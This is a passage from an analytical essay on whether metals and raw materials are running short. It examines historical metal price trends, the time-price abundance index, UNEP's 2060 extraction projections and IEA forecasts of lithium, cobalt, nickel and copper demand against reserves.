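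Her data stopped near the price peak of the 1970s, which pulled the end of each curve upwards. Real metal prices then mostly fell for two decades. In 1996 Peter Berck and Michael Roberts repeated the exercise with later data and a method that allowed the trend to shift unpredictably, and found much weaker evidence that prices would rise. A U-shaped curve is also a risky basis for a forecast, because once it turns up, it keeps rising at an increasing rate.

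Studies that end when prices are low exaggerate the long-term decline. Paul Cashin and John McDermott (2002) found that The Economist's index of industrial commodity prices fell by about 1% a year in real terms between 1862 and 1999, or roughly three-quarters in total. That period ended just before the Chinese boom. Kirchner notes that most research up to the late 1990s found a downward trend, and that results have been more mixed since prices recovered.

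David Jacks, an economist who has collected real commodity prices back to 1850, separates the long trend from decades-long cycles and shorter booms and busts. In *From Boom to Bust* (2013) he found that energy and minerals had tended to rise in price, while crops had become cheaper. His data also show a modest rise in overall commodity prices since 1950. Jacks weights each commodity by the value of its production, so oil counts for far more than tin. An index that gave every commodity the same weight would reflect less of the rise in oil and more of the fall in crops.

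Even with these data, the comparison depends on the starting year. According to Kirchner, Jacks's index of 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980 but higher than in 1950. The index covers four of the metals in the bet. Of these, only copper and chromium were more expensive in 2024 than in 1980, and only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900.

Another difficulty is that "the price of chromium" can refer to several products. In the USGS figures, ore went from $63 a tonne in 1980 to $230 in 2010, a real rise of 38%. Ferrochromium went from $972 to $2,400, a real fall of about 7%. A price index for chromium metal can differ from both, which may be why the metal looks so cheap in the 2025 table while Kirchner finds that chromium has become more expensive.

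Small errors in measuring inflation add up over a century. Official price indexes often miss improvements in quality, such as more reliable cars, and count part of the higher price as inflation. If an index overstates inflation by 1% a year, a metal whose measured real price stayed flat for 100 years actually became 2.7 times as expensive. In 2006 Peter Svedberg and Tilton corrected US price indexes for this error and found that copper's real price had risen since 1870, whereas the uncorrected figures showed a fall. The Council on Foreign Relations found that The Economist's index leads to the same conclusion whether it is adjusted for inflation with consumer prices or with the price index for the whole economy. But both measures may overstate inflation, so this check is weaker than it seems.

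It is therefore unclear from the long record whether real metal prices have drifted slightly up or down, but much clearer that they have not risen steeply. According to Our World in Data, the world now mines about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900. If depletion had been the main influence on prices, that growth should have made both metals far more expensive.

### Pricing resources in hours of work

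Pooley and Tupy avoid the problem of measuring inflation by dividing a commodity's price by hourly income. The result, which they call a time price, is the number of hours someone must work to buy it. Their Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026) applies this to 50 commodities, including food and fuels as well as metals. The average time price fell by 70.9% between 1980 and 2025, so an hour of work bought 1 ÷ 0.291 ≈ 3.44 times as much. The index then multiplies this by population growth:

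1.850 × 3.44 × 100 ≈ 636.4.

The index started at 100 in 1980, reached 700.8 in 2020, fell during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and stood at 619.2 in 2024. All 50 commodities took fewer hours of work to buy in 2025 than in 1980, although 23 had become less affordable over the last year.

Human Progress argues that the real price of a good is the working time needed to buy it, and that innovation benefits people through higher pay as well as lower prices. This is a good reason to measure living standards with time prices. But they are seriously flawed as a measure of resource supply, because they fall whenever pay grows faster than prices, whatever the reason. Suppose a metal's real price stays the same for 45 years while real pay doubles, perhaps because offices have better computers. An hour of work then buys twice as much of the metal. With population growth of 85%,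 the index for that metal rises from 100 to 370, although the metal has become no easier to find or mine.

Multiplying by population makes the number harder to interpret. If everyone could afford only as much as before, the index would still rise as the population grew. Human Progress concludes that the world is more than six times better supplied "per capita", but that number is the total for the whole population. Its per-person figure is 3.44.

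Pooley and Tupy calculate that the time price of the bet's five-metal basket fell by 87% in the United States between 1900 and 2019. The basket's dollar price rose about 30-fold, while the hourly pay of blue-collar workers rose about 236-fold. US consumer prices also rose about 30-fold, so the basket's real price hardly changed, and nearly all of the fall in its time price came from higher real pay.

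## The UNEP Global Resources Outlook

The International Resource Panel, a group of scientists that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up in 2007, estimates how much material people extract and how much damage they do by extracting it, neither of which metal prices measure. The panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* projects that the world will extract almost 60% more material in 2060 than in 2020 if present trends continue.

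### Counting by weight

The panel adds up the weight of everything people harvest, mine or quarry for use in a year, apart from water. It calls the total "resource use", but the figure does not include the deposits that remain.

| Group | Examples | 1970 (billion tonnes) | 2020 (billion tonnes) | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass | Crops, grazed grass, wood, wild fish | 12.6 | 24.8 | 26% |
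| Fossil fuels | Coal, oil, gas | 6.1 | 15.4 | 16% |
| Metal ores | Iron, copper and aluminium ores | 2.7 | 9.6 | 10% |
| Non-metallic minerals | Sand, gravel, limestone, clay | 9.6 | 45.3 | 48% |
| Total | | 30.9 | 95.1 | 100% |

Sand, gravel and other non-metallic minerals account for more than half of the growth since 1970, and their tonnage far exceeds that of most metals. According to the U.S. Geological Survey, the world's mines produced roughly 240,000 tonnes of lithium in 2024. A 1% increase in non-metallic minerals adds 453 million tonnes, almost 1,900 times as much.

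The panel counts metals by the weight of the ore, which narrows the gap a little. Hard-rock lithium ore contains about 0.5% lithium, so if all lithium came from such rock, miners would dig about 48 million tonnes of ore, or 0.05% of world extraction. A tenfold increase in lithium output would then raise the total by less than half a percent.

Because extraction is measured in tonnes of ore rather than metal, the total can rise even when copper use does not. If the copper content of ore falls from 1% to 0.5%, miners must dig 200 tonnes of ore instead of 100 for each tonne of copper.

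The method behind these figures, material-flow accounting, rests on the conservation of mass. In 2019 the world extracted 96.2 billion tonnes and recycled another 9.5 billion. Fuel also takes up oxygen as it burns, and water evaporates from crops and waste, so the accounts need a balancing item on each side:

96.2 + 9.5 + 54.1 = 87.0 + 41.8 + 31.0 billion tonnes.

The balancing items are 54.1 and 41.8 billion tonnes. The 87.0 billion tonnes became waste, emissions or material for recycling. The remaining 31.0 billion stayed in the economy as new buildings, roads, machines and other lasting goods.

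A country's measured material use depends on whether the materials used to make its exports are attributed to it or to the buyer. If a country mines 200 tonnes of ore, smelts it into 2 tonnes of copper and sells the copper abroad, its domestic material consumption (extraction plus imports minus exports) is 198 tonnes, and the buyer's is 2. The material footprint instead assigns all 200 tonnes to the country whose people finally use the copper. Globally, the two measures are equal, apart from rounding.

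### How the panel gets to 60%

The projection comes from the Historical Trends scenario, in which governments keep their current policies, including announced climate commitments. UNEP's methodological annexes describe four linked models. GTEM, which produces the total, represents the world economy as 34 countries and regions and more than 30 industries. At each time step, it finds the prices at which supply matches demand and converts economic activity into tonnes of 61 materials. The other three models add detail on land, energy, buildings and vehicles.

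The modellers used the same population and economic output figures for all four. The output figures are actual data to 2020, the International Monetary Fund's projection to 2027 and a long-term growth path from OECD economists after that. In these figures, population grows by 23% between 2020 and 2060, and output by about 150%.

UNEP splits the result by population, output per person and extraction per dollar of output, a method that Ehrlich and Holdren introduced in 1971. In billion tonnes, its breakdown is

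102.0 + 17.4 + 127.7 − 85.0 = 162.1.

Global extraction starts at 102.0 billion tonnes in 2020. Population growth adds 17.4 billion and higher incomes add 127.7 billion, while a fall in extraction per dollar removes 85.0 billion. In the model, extraction per dollar falls mostly because people spend more of their income on services and middle-income countries finish building their basic infrastructure, and less because technology improves within each industry.

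The forecasts of 1952 and 1981 were wrong mainly because they overestimated material use per dollar, so this last term deserves the most attention. In Historical Trends, the panel assumes that extraction per dollar falls by about 1.1% a year. Despite the scenario's name, this is faster than the improvement between 1970 and 2020, when output per tonne rose by only 0.7% a year. At the old rate, extraction would reach about 190 billion tonnes in 2060, an increase of nearly 90%.

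The projected rise of 60% over 40 years is about 1.2% a year, roughly half the 2.3% average that UNEP gives for 1970 to 2024. Growth was 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2012, when China and other middle-income countries were building fast, and 1% a year from 2012 to 2020, slightly below the projected rate. In the projection, extraction climbs until about 2050 and then levels off.

One weakness of the projection is its starting point. The 102.0 billion tonnes for 2020 is a model result, 7% higher than the 95.1 billion in the panel's own accounts. Measured from the accounts, the rise to 162.1 billion would be 70%.

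In GTEM, unlike in World3 and Leontief's model, buyers respond to prices. But UNEP acknowledges that the modelling does not fully include the rising cost of extraction as deposits get worse, or the economic damage from climate change and pollution. It projects how much people would want to use if supply kept up, so it cannot show whether supply will keep up.

### What the sustainability scenario changes

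The panel's other scenario, Sustainability Transition, starts with the same economy but changes policy and behaviour. Governments tax every tonne of newly extracted material, at a rate 30% higher for non-renewable materials, and use the money to fund research and cut other taxes. They also tax carbon and divide the revenue equally among everyone in the world. People eat less meat than they otherwise would, and food waste halves by 2050.

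Many of the savings come from buildings and vehicles. New buildings last 30% to 90% longer, a fifth of new housing uses timber in place of much of the steel and concrete, and cars last 18 years instead of 15. Reuse and recycling rates also rise. The annexes give these assumptions for living space:

| Region | 2020 (m² per person) | 2060, Historical Trends | 2060, with resource efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
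| North America | 54.3 | 56.6 | 30.4 |
| Europe | 41.3 | 49.3 | 30.7 |
| Africa | 10.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The North American figure makes it hard to accept UNEP's claim that the scenario's changes are "socially and technologically feasible". Even if the population grew by a fifth, total housing area would have to shrink by about a third in 40 years, although the scenario assumes that new buildings will last longer.

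With all the measures combined, extraction peaks in about 2045. UNEP's text puts extraction in 2060 at 20% above the 2020 level, but the breakdown by measure gives 115.4 billion tonnes, only 13% above. The lower figure fits better with the headline claim that the policies would cut material use by about 30% compared with the Historical Trends scenario.

In the breakdown, better technology alone would raise extraction by 3.4 billion tonnes, a rebound effect like the one Jevons described for coal. The levy is meant to prevent this. Under the full set of policies, the world economy would be about 3% larger in 2060 than in Historical Trends, though this depends on governments spending the levy revenue well. UNEP warns that badly designed measures could slow growth.

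### How the projections changed

The panel had published long-term figures before it began the Outlook series. *Decoupling Natural Resource Use and Environmental Impacts from Economic Growth* (2011) estimated that resource use would reach 140 billion tonnes a year by 2050 if rich countries kept their use per person at the level of 2000 and poorer countries caught up. This was one of three scenarios, not a plain forecast. The two stricter scenarios gave 70 and 50 billion tonnes.

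*Global Material Flows and Resource Productivity* (2016), by Heinz Schandl and other panel authors, estimated that 9 billion people would need 180 billion tonnes of materials by 2050 if countries kept providing housing, transport, food and energy in the same way. Steve Hatfield-Dodds, Schandl and colleagues (2017) used an economic model and got 184 billion tonnes. The first *Global Resources Outlook* (2019) extended the projection to 2060. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a separate projection the same year in its *Global Material Resources Outlook to 2060*.

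| Projection | Base year | End year | Billion tonnes | Implied annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 2011 | 2000 | 2050 | 49 to 140 | 2.1% |
| Panel, 2016 | 2010 | 2050 | 70 to 180 | 2.4% |
| Panel, 2019 | 2015 | 2060 | about 90 to 190 | 1.7% |
| OECD, 2019 | 2011 | 2060 | 79 to 167 | 1.5% |
| Panel, 2024 | 2020 | 2060 | 102 to 162 | 1.2% |

The panel raised its forecast growth rate once and then lowered it twice. The 2011 report relied on data from before most of China's construction boom, while the 2016 report covered the whole boom. By 2019 growth had slowed, and both the panel and the OECD expected economies to shift towards services. The 2024 edition adds the pandemic's effect on output and newer climate policies. Each of these changes would tend to lower the forecast, but their separate contributions are hard to tell apart.

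Part of the change in projections between editions comes from revised estimates of past extraction. The panel now puts extraction in 1970 at 30.9 billion tonnes, up from 22 billion in its 2016 estimate. Sand and gravel are the main difficulty because few countries measure how much they dig. Accountants estimate much of it by assuming roughly five tonnes of sand and gravel for each tonne of cement. The world makes about 4 billion tonnes of cement a year, so raising that ratio from 5 to 5.5 adds 2 billion tonnes to estimated annual extraction.

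The growth rates in the 2024 edition imply that extraction was about 58 billion tonnes in 2000 and 82 billion in 2010. If the earlier projections had started from those figures and grown at their original rates, the 2011 projection would have reached 166 billion tonnes in 2050 and the 2016 projection 211 billion. The latest projection levels off at about 160 billion tonnes around 2050, roughly back to the adjusted 2011 figure.

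### Checking the projections against the accounts

The latest total the Outlook gives from the accounts is for 2020. The next table assumes that each projection grew steadily from its base year, using first the published base figure and then the one implied by the revised accounts.

| Projection | Path in 2020, published base | Error | Path in 2020, revised base | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 2011 | 75 | −22% | 88 | −7% |
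| Panel, 2016 | 89 | −7% | 104 | +9% |
| Panel, 2019 | 98 | +3% | 98 | +3% |
| OECD, 2019 | 91 | −5% | 97 | +2% |

The revision reverses the verdict on the 2016 projection. On its own figures, the projection seems to have been too low, but only because it started from an underestimate of how much the world was already extracting. The growth it projected was too high, because the boom had ended. The 2011 projection was too low on either basis. The two from 2019 did well, but they have been tested over only a few years. The pandemic explains part of their remaining error, because extraction fell by about 1% in 2020.

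For 2024 the Outlook gives 106.6 billion tonnes, close to the 106.8 billion expected from steady growth between 102.0 and 162.1 billion. This match doesn't test the forecast, because the panel produced the 2024 figure with its own models. The 2024 figure implies growth of 2.9% a year after 2020, which may be too fast. China's cement output fell from about 2.4 billion tonnes in 2020 to 1.8 billion in 2024, according to official figures. At five tonnes of sand and gravel per tonne of cement, that would cut extraction by about 3 billion tonnes, unless builders in other countries made up the difference.

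Even a reliable figure for 2024 or 2025 could not show whether a projection for 2060 is right. Over five years, growth of 1.2% a year adds 6.1% and growth of 1% adds 5.1%. The difference is about 1 billion tonnes, much less than the gap of 7 billion tonnes between the model and the accounts in 2020. By 2060 the same difference in growth would amount to more than 10 billion tonnes. A short period can also fall entirely within one boom or slump, and Historical Trends projects no levelling-off until about 2050.

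Developments in a few large countries will matter more than the next few years of world totals. China extracted about a third of the world's materials in 2020, or 22 tonnes per person. India extracted 5 tonnes per person. If India extracted 22 tonnes per person at its present population, world extraction would rise by about 24 billion tonnes, or 40% of the increase the panel projects.

### Damage and unequal use

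Most of the warnings in the Outlook concern what extraction does to the environment. According to UNEP, extracting and processing materials, including food and fuels, causes more than 55% of greenhouse gas emissions and about 40% of the health damage from fine particles in the air. Growing crops and timber causes more than 90% of the species loss due to land use. When it launched the report in March 2024, the International Resource Panel described the projected 60% rise in extraction as "driving increasing damage and risks".

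The Outlook's other main subject is who uses the materials. High-income countries have a material footprint of about 24 tonnes per person, six times that of low-income countries, and cause ten times as much climate damage per person. In the sustainability scenario, material use therefore falls in high-income countries but rises in low-income countries to about 7 tonnes per person, which UNEP considers consistent with a decent standard of living.

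The Outlook mentions depletion as a reason to track materials, but it does not forecast that any will run out. Its glossary states that metals "cannot be depleted in an absolute sense", much as Tilton argued.

Falling metal prices, which won Simon his bet, would therefore not refute the panel. Cheaper copper could even increase environmental damage by leading people to mine more of it. A long period in which extraction grew while environmental damage fell would be better evidence against the panel. UNEP reports that this has not happened worldwide. All the impacts it tracks increased between 2015 and 2023, with a few temporary exceptions such as during the pandemic.

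### Minerals for clean energy

The Outlook covers metals for batteries, wind turbines and power lines only briefly and leaves detailed demand projections to others. In the foreword, UNEP's director Inger Andersen writes that keeping warming below 2°C by 2050 will require more than 3 billion tonnes of energy-transition minerals and metals. The world extracts that weight of material every 12 days, and in 2020 it extracted five times as much coal, oil and gas. These comparisons somewhat understate the mining required, because miners have to dig many tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper or nickel.

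UNEP warns of "potential risks of imminent supply/demand imbalances" for these minerals. The causes it lists are the long wait between finding a deposit and selling the metal, competition from other uses, commodity prices, the concentration of mining and processing in a few places, and conflicts over mines, especially on indigenous peoples' land in the Amazon countries. These could slow supply or let someone withhold it even if the metal is not running out.

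In the panel's modelling, the shift to clean energy reduces total extraction. The sustainability scenario needs more material for power stations, grids and storage in 2040 than it would without climate policy, but its climate measures as a whole cut extraction by about 13 billion tonnes a year by 2060, about half of it fossil fuels. A study that UNEP cites also found that mining for coal power harms about ten times as much biodiversity per unit of electricity as mining for renewable power does.

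### The trouble with tonnes

The panel's total counts a tonne of gravel the same as a tonne of mercury. Ester van der Voet, Lauran van Oers and Igor Nikolic objected to this kind of accounting in *Dematerialization* (2004), because a kilogram of one material can have a far greater environmental impact than a kilogram of another. A country that quarried a million tonnes less gravel and mined half a million tonnes more gold ore could report the lower total as progress, even if the mining poisoned its rivers. Van der Voet later helped write the scenario chapter of the 2024 Outlook.

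The Outlook contains plenty of evidence for the objection. Biomass is a quarter of the weight but causes almost all of the species loss from land use. Metals and non-metallic minerals are 58% of the weight, and extracting and processing them produces 17% of greenhouse gas emissions.

UNEP accepts much of this. It writes that domestic material consumption, an official measure of progress towards the UN's development goals, combines materials with "radically different environmental impacts per tonne". It defends the measure by arguing that everything an economy takes in must eventually leave it as waste or emissions, so the weight shows how much a country will one day have to dispose of. Governments can also compile the figures quickly and cheaply, which makes them useful as an early warning. UNEP wants countries to use the material footprint as well, to account for imports. It calculates the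 harm separately, as climate damage, species loss, water stress and air pollution.

This is a good reason to keep the accounts, but a weaker reason to lead with total tonnage. In the Historical Trends scenario, extraction rises by 59% and greenhouse gas emissions rise by 23%. In the sustainability scenario, extraction rises by 13% to 20% while emissions fall by more than 80%. A reader who knew only the tonnage would expect climate damage to get worse in both scenarios.

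## Mineral demand for net zero: the IEA projections and the size of reserves

The most widely used projections for battery and power-line metals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after the first oil shock. The IEA published its first major study of minerals in 2021 and now revises its figures every year. It examines whether mines and refineries can grow fast enough and, increasingly, whether a few countries will withhold what they produce. It does not expect lithium, nickel or copper to run out.

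### The 2021 projections

The IEA's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) has two main scenarios. The Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) follows the policies governments had adopted or announced. The Sustainable Development Scenario (SDS) follows a path that keeps global warming well below 2°C. In both, the IEA estimated mineral demand from the equipment needed and allowed for expected savings of material.

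The corrected 2022 version of the IEA's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* projects that energy technologies will need 42 times as much lithium in 2040 as in 2020 under the Sustainable Development Scenario (SDS). The multiples for other minerals are 25 for graphite, 21 for cobalt, 19 for nickel and 7 for rare earths. Demand for all the minerals together quadruples, or grows sixfold if the world reaches net zero by 2050.

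These multiples are so large partly because they leave out other uses. Energy technologies used about 22,000 tonnes of lithium in 2020, 30% of the total, so a 42-fold rise would bring their demand to roughly 920,000 tonnes in 2040. (The IEA counts lithium metal, one tonne of which equals 5.32 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent.) If other uses grow to about 120,000 tonnes by then, as the agency now expects, total lithium demand would be 14 times the 2020 level but only four times the 2025 level.

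The agency also ran 11 alternative cases. Lithium demand was lowest, at 13 times the 2020 level, if grid operators chose vanadium batteries under STEPS, and highest, at 51 times, if solid-state batteries arrived early under the SDS. Cobalt demand ranged from 6 to 30 times the 2020 level, and rare earth demand from 3 to 7 times. The IEA considered climate policy the largest source of uncertainty.

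### Revisions up to 2026

The agency later replaced the SDS with two scenarios. In the Announced Pledges Scenario (APS), governments meet all their energy and climate targets. In the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE), the world limits warming to 1.5°C. The APS is closer to the SDS, so the next table compares the SDS and APS for 2040. The SDS figures for lithium and cobalt are estimates based on the multiples, and the APS figures come from the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025*.

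| Use in 2040 (thousand tonnes) | 2021 report, SDS | 2025 edition, APS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium, all energy uses | about 920 | 1,081 | about +17% |
| Cobalt, all energy uses | about 440 | 184 | about −58% |
| Nickel, electric vehicles | 3,300 | 2,475 | −25% |
| Copper, power grids | nearly 10,000 | 8,073 | about −19% |
| Rare earths, electric vehicles | 35 | 42 | +20% |

The cobalt projection fell so much mainly because carmakers adopted cobalt-free LFP batteries much faster than the agency had assumed. Grids used about 4.9 million tonnes of copper in 2024, close to the 5 million listed for 2020 in the 2021 report.

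The 2025 edition also gives total demand, including uses outside energy. Its rare earth figures cover only the four elements used in permanent magnets.

| Total demand (thousand tonnes) | 2024 | 2040, STEPS | 2040, APS | 2040, NZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 205 | 928 | 1,200 | 1,546 |
| Nickel | 3,371 | 5,685 | 6,233 | 7,079 |
| Cobalt | 221 | 330 | 374 | 437 |
| Copper | 26,717 | 34,137 | 36,740 | 39,480 |
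| Magnet rare earths | 91 | 150 | 163 | 172 |

The IEA's *Lithium* (2024) had projected APS demand of 1,326,000 tonnes in 2040; the 2025 edition's figure was about 10% lower. The IEA's *Nickel* (2024) had projected 6,238,000 tonnes, almost exactly the same as the 2025 edition.

Multiples give a less accurate picture of these revisions because each edition starts from a later year. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2024* (2024) projected that lithium demand in the NZE would grow ninefold by 2040, which implies about 1.49 million tonnes, given demand of 165,000 tonnes in 2023. The 2025 edition has a higher figure, 1.55 million tonnes, but this is only 7.5 times demand in 2024.

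The 2025 edition of the IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* projected that lithium demand would grow fivefold by 2040 under the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS). The IEA now expects it to rise "over threefold", but from a higher starting level. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that lithium demand grew by about 25% a year over the past two years, which puts it at roughly 260,000 tonnes in 2025. Three times that is 780,000 tonnes, and "over threefold" means somewhat more. The 2025 edition's "fivefold" was 4.5 times before rounding, or 928,000 tonnes, so the projection for 2040 fell by 16% at most.

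The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) suggests an even smaller revision. Its ratios imply that the world would use about 8.7 million tonnes of lithium between 2026 and 2040 under STEPS. Linear interpolation between the years in the 2025 edition gives 9 million.

The other projections changed little in 2026. The agency still expects copper demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes to 2040, and demand for nickel and rare earths to grow by 50% to 90%. It expects less growth in cobalt demand than before.

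### Supply gaps that closed and reopened

In 2021 the IEA estimated that existing mines and those under construction would supply only half of the lithium and cobalt that the SDS required in 2030, and 80% of the copper. Miners then expanded much faster than this suggested, raising lithium output from 107,000 tonnes in 2021 to 255,000 in 2024, and cobalt output from 179,000 to 273,000 tonnes, well above cobalt demand in 2024. In the 2025 edition, the IEA expected enough output of both metals in 2030 to meet demand under STEPS, a less demanding scenario than the SDS.

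The cobalt gap has since reopened because the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines about two-thirds of the world's cobalt, introduced export quotas. The IEA now expects cobalt supply in 2035 to fall more than 25% short of demand, compared with just over 15% in its previous estimate. The gaps for lithium and copper narrowed over the same year.

Supply gaps projected for the more distant future are easy to misread, because the IEA's base case counts only existing mines, those under construction and projects with a high chance of going ahead. In this case, lithium output falls from 471,000 tonnes in 2030 to 418,000 in 2040, while STEPS demand doubles. Companies have not yet announced most of the new mines that could open by 2040, just as they do not prove reserves that they will not need for decades. Assuming that no more projects will be announced is a version of the fixed-stock assumption.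 A gap ten years away is a more serious warning, because mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production, according to the 2021 report.

### Demand in 2025 and the 2021 scenarios

The 2021 report puts battery demand from electric vehicles at 160 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2020 and projects that it will reach nearly 1,800 GWh by 2040 under STEPS and 6,200 GWh under the SDS. The table gives two simple paths to those end points, one growing by the same percentage every year and the other by the same amount.

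| Vehicle batteries in 2025 (GWh) | Constant percentage growth | Same increase every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 report, STEPS | 290 | 570 |
| 2021 report, SDS | 400 | 1,670 |

Actual battery demand in 2025 was more than 1,500 GWh, including batteries for the grid. Even if a third of this went to other uses, vehicles would still have taken about 1,000 GWh, which is well above both STEPS paths and between the two SDS paths. Energy uses of lithium, at about 180,000 tonnes in 2025, were also between the SDS paths, which give 56,000 tonnes with constant percentage growth and about 250,000 with equal annual increases.

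The Paley Commission and the forecasters of the 1970s usually overestimated demand, but STEPS underestimated it because governments later adopted stronger policies than it assumed. Although STEPS was not a forecast, the IEA described it as "an indication of where the energy system is heading", and a mining company that planned for it would have built too few lithium mines. A company that relied on the SDS for cobalt would probably have built too many mines, even though the SDS came closer to the actual growth of batteries.

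### Why other institutions got different figures

The World Bank's *Minerals for Climate Action* (2020) appeared a year before the IEA's first report. It is known for its estimate of more than 3 billion tonnes, which UNEP's director later used. The next table compares the World Bank's projections for a 2°C scenario with the IEA's APS. Both columns cover only energy uses.

| Demand in 2050 (thousand tonnes) | World Bank, 2020 | IEA, 2025 edition |
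|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 415 | 1,389 |
| Cobalt | 644 | 240 |
| Nickel | 2,268 | 4,033 |
| Copper | 1,378 | 17,176 |
| Graphite | 4,590 | 4,816 |

The IEA's copper figure is 12 times the World Bank's, mainly because the World Bank counted power generation and storage but left out power lines. Grids account for 7.5 million tonnes of the IEA's figure. The wiring and motors of electric vehicles account for much of the remaining difference.

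The World Bank's lithium figure is lower than the IEA's because it used older energy scenarios with far fewer batteries. Its cobalt figure is higher because it assumed much more cobalt in each battery. The two graphite figures are close, but only for 2050. The IEA projects that graphite demand for energy uses will be 7.6 million tonnes in 2040 and then fall.

Reviews of more studies found similar disagreements. The International Energy Forum (IEF) compared reports published by eight organisations between 2019 and 2023. *Critical mineral demand estimates for low-carbon technologies* (Calderon et al., 2024) reviewed the main institutional projections and also found large differences in scope and assumptions. A single institution's projections can vary just as widely. The highest cobalt figure in the IEA's 11 cases is five times the lowest, while the World Bank's cobalt figure is less than three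 times the IEA's.

An average of the published projections would mean little because their copper totals do not all include power lines. Comparing the studies' climate scenarios or battery types first requires checking which uses each study counts.

### Are reserves large enough?

The world has about 37 million tonnes of lithium reserves, according to the IEA. This is roughly two and a half times total demand from 2026 to 2040 in the NZE, and more than four times total demand in STEPS. Lithium resources are about four times as large as reserves. Nickel and cobalt reserves are one and a half to two times NZE demand over the same years.

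Whether reserves are large enough depends partly on the year in which the calculation ends. In the 2025 edition, NZE lithium demand rises to 1.83 million tonnes a year by 2050. With no new reserves and no recycling, lithium reserves would run out in about 2053 and nickel reserves between the mid-2040s and the early 2050s. The IEA's comparison shows that today's reserves are enough until 2040, but meeting demand after that depends on new reserves or recycling.

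New reserves have been plentiful so far. Lithium reserves grew by about 75% between 2020 and 2025, from roughly 21 to 37 million tonnes. Miners extracted only about 1 million tonnes in that time, so companies added some 17 tonnes of reserves for every tonne mined. These additions came during and just after a price boom, and the pace may not last. The IEA reports that spending on lithium exploration fell by around 45% in 2025.

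Governments can also make reserves unavailable by restricting mining. *Beyond Extraction* (2026), a study by the Institute for Sustainable Futures that Greenpeace published, compares demand for cobalt, lithium and nickel with reserves and maps areas where mining would be restricted.

Seaver Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion similar to the IEA's for a different group of materials. In *Future demand for electricity generation materials under different climate mitigation scenarios*, they calculated what power stations, wind turbines and solar panels would need between 2020 and 2050 in 75 scenarios. Total demand did not exceed world reserves for any material they studied, though annual output of some, including neodymium, dysprosium and tellurium, might have to grow considerably. They did not count batteries, vehicles or power lines, so their result does not show whether there is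 enough lithium or copper.

### Michaux and the four-week battery

Simon Michaux, a researcher at the Geological Survey of Finland, came to the opposite conclusion in a 2021 study of what it would take to replace fossil fuels completely. He argued that a grid running largely on wind and solar power would need enough storage to get through the northern winter. He chose a buffer of four weeks' wind and solar output, or 573 terawatt-hours (TWh), and calculated that storing all of it in lithium-ion batteries would take far more metal than reserves contain.

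For lithium, this result depends largely on how long the buffer must last. Batteries now contain about 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour, so the requirement is easy to recalculate for other buffer lengths. Michaux's later work also tested buffers from six hours to twelve weeks.

| Length of buffer | Storage (TWh) | Lithium needed (million tonnes) | Share of present reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
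| 6 hours | 5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 48 hours | 41 | 4 | 11% |
| 4 weeks | 573 | 57 | 155% |
| 12 weeks | 1,720 | 172 | 465% |

Michaux himself estimated that one battery for every vehicle in the world, except the heaviest trucks, would have used less than half of the lithium reserves of 2018, which were about 14 million tonnes. Today's reserves are well over twice that.

Michaux was right that short-term batteries cannot supply a country through weeks of little wind and sun, but his assumption that lithium batteries would do this job is weak. A battery that charges and discharges every day can earn money 365 times a year, while one kept for winter may earn it only once or twice. Hydropower reservoirs, hydrogen, spare wind and solar capacity or backup power stations would usually be cheaper for such rare use. In the IEA's NZE, grid batteries use 109,000 tonnes of lithium in 2040, enough for about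 1.1 TWh. At that rate, building Michaux's buffer would take more than 500 years. His calculation is good evidence against storing a month of electricity in lithium batteries, but it does not show that a net-zero energy system is impossible.

### Europe's share of the reserves

*Materealistic?* (Mutke, Finke and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 studies that model a European energy system with very low emissions. It calculated how much of each of 19 materials would be needed to build the wind, solar, battery, electrolyser and concentrated solar capacity in each study. It then compared these amounts with 5.6% of current world reserves, a percentage equal to Europe's share of world population.

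In at least some of the studies, demand exceeded this share for seven materials. Most studies put demand for gallium, indium, iridium and tellurium at about ten times the share. A minority put demand for silver, selenium and vanadium above it. Lithium demand stayed well below the share, even after the researchers added demand from outside the energy sector. But the five technologies did not include electric vehicles, which are now the largest users of lithium.

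The "raw material reserves" that European models exceed, according to the paper's subtitle, are Europe's equal per-person share of world reserves, which is 5.6%. Demand ten times that share would still be only 56% of world reserves. If reserves were shared by economic output, Europe's share would be 16.7%. Demand in most studies would still exceed that limit for iridium, tellurium, gallium and indium, but in few or none for the other three materials. The equal share is still a useful test, because if every region built the same equipment per person, world demand would exceed world reserves by the same factor.

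Mineral demand also depends on the type of solar panel. Demand for gallium, indium, selenium and tellurium comes mostly from thin-film panels, while ordinary silicon panels need silver. Different assumptions about such designs and about material savings changed the ratio of demand to reserves by a factor of two to seven. A shortage of tellurium would limit one type of solar panel, but builders could use another. Iridium is harder to avoid in the type of electrolyser the researchers assumed, though other types do not need it.

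Mutke and colleagues' stronger argument is that companies recover gallium, indium, selenium and tellurium mainly as by-products of other metals, so a higher price may not bring much more supply. Tellurium output, for example, depends largely on how much copper the world refines. The rapid growth in lithium reserves is therefore poor evidence that reserves of these metals would grow in the same way.

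### The IMF's price scenarios

Even if reserves are large enough, metals could become very expensive while supply catches up. *Energy Transition Metals* (2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Lukas Boer, Andrea Pescatori and Martin Stuermer, estimated how far the prices of copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium would have to rise for supply to match the IEA's demand scenarios.

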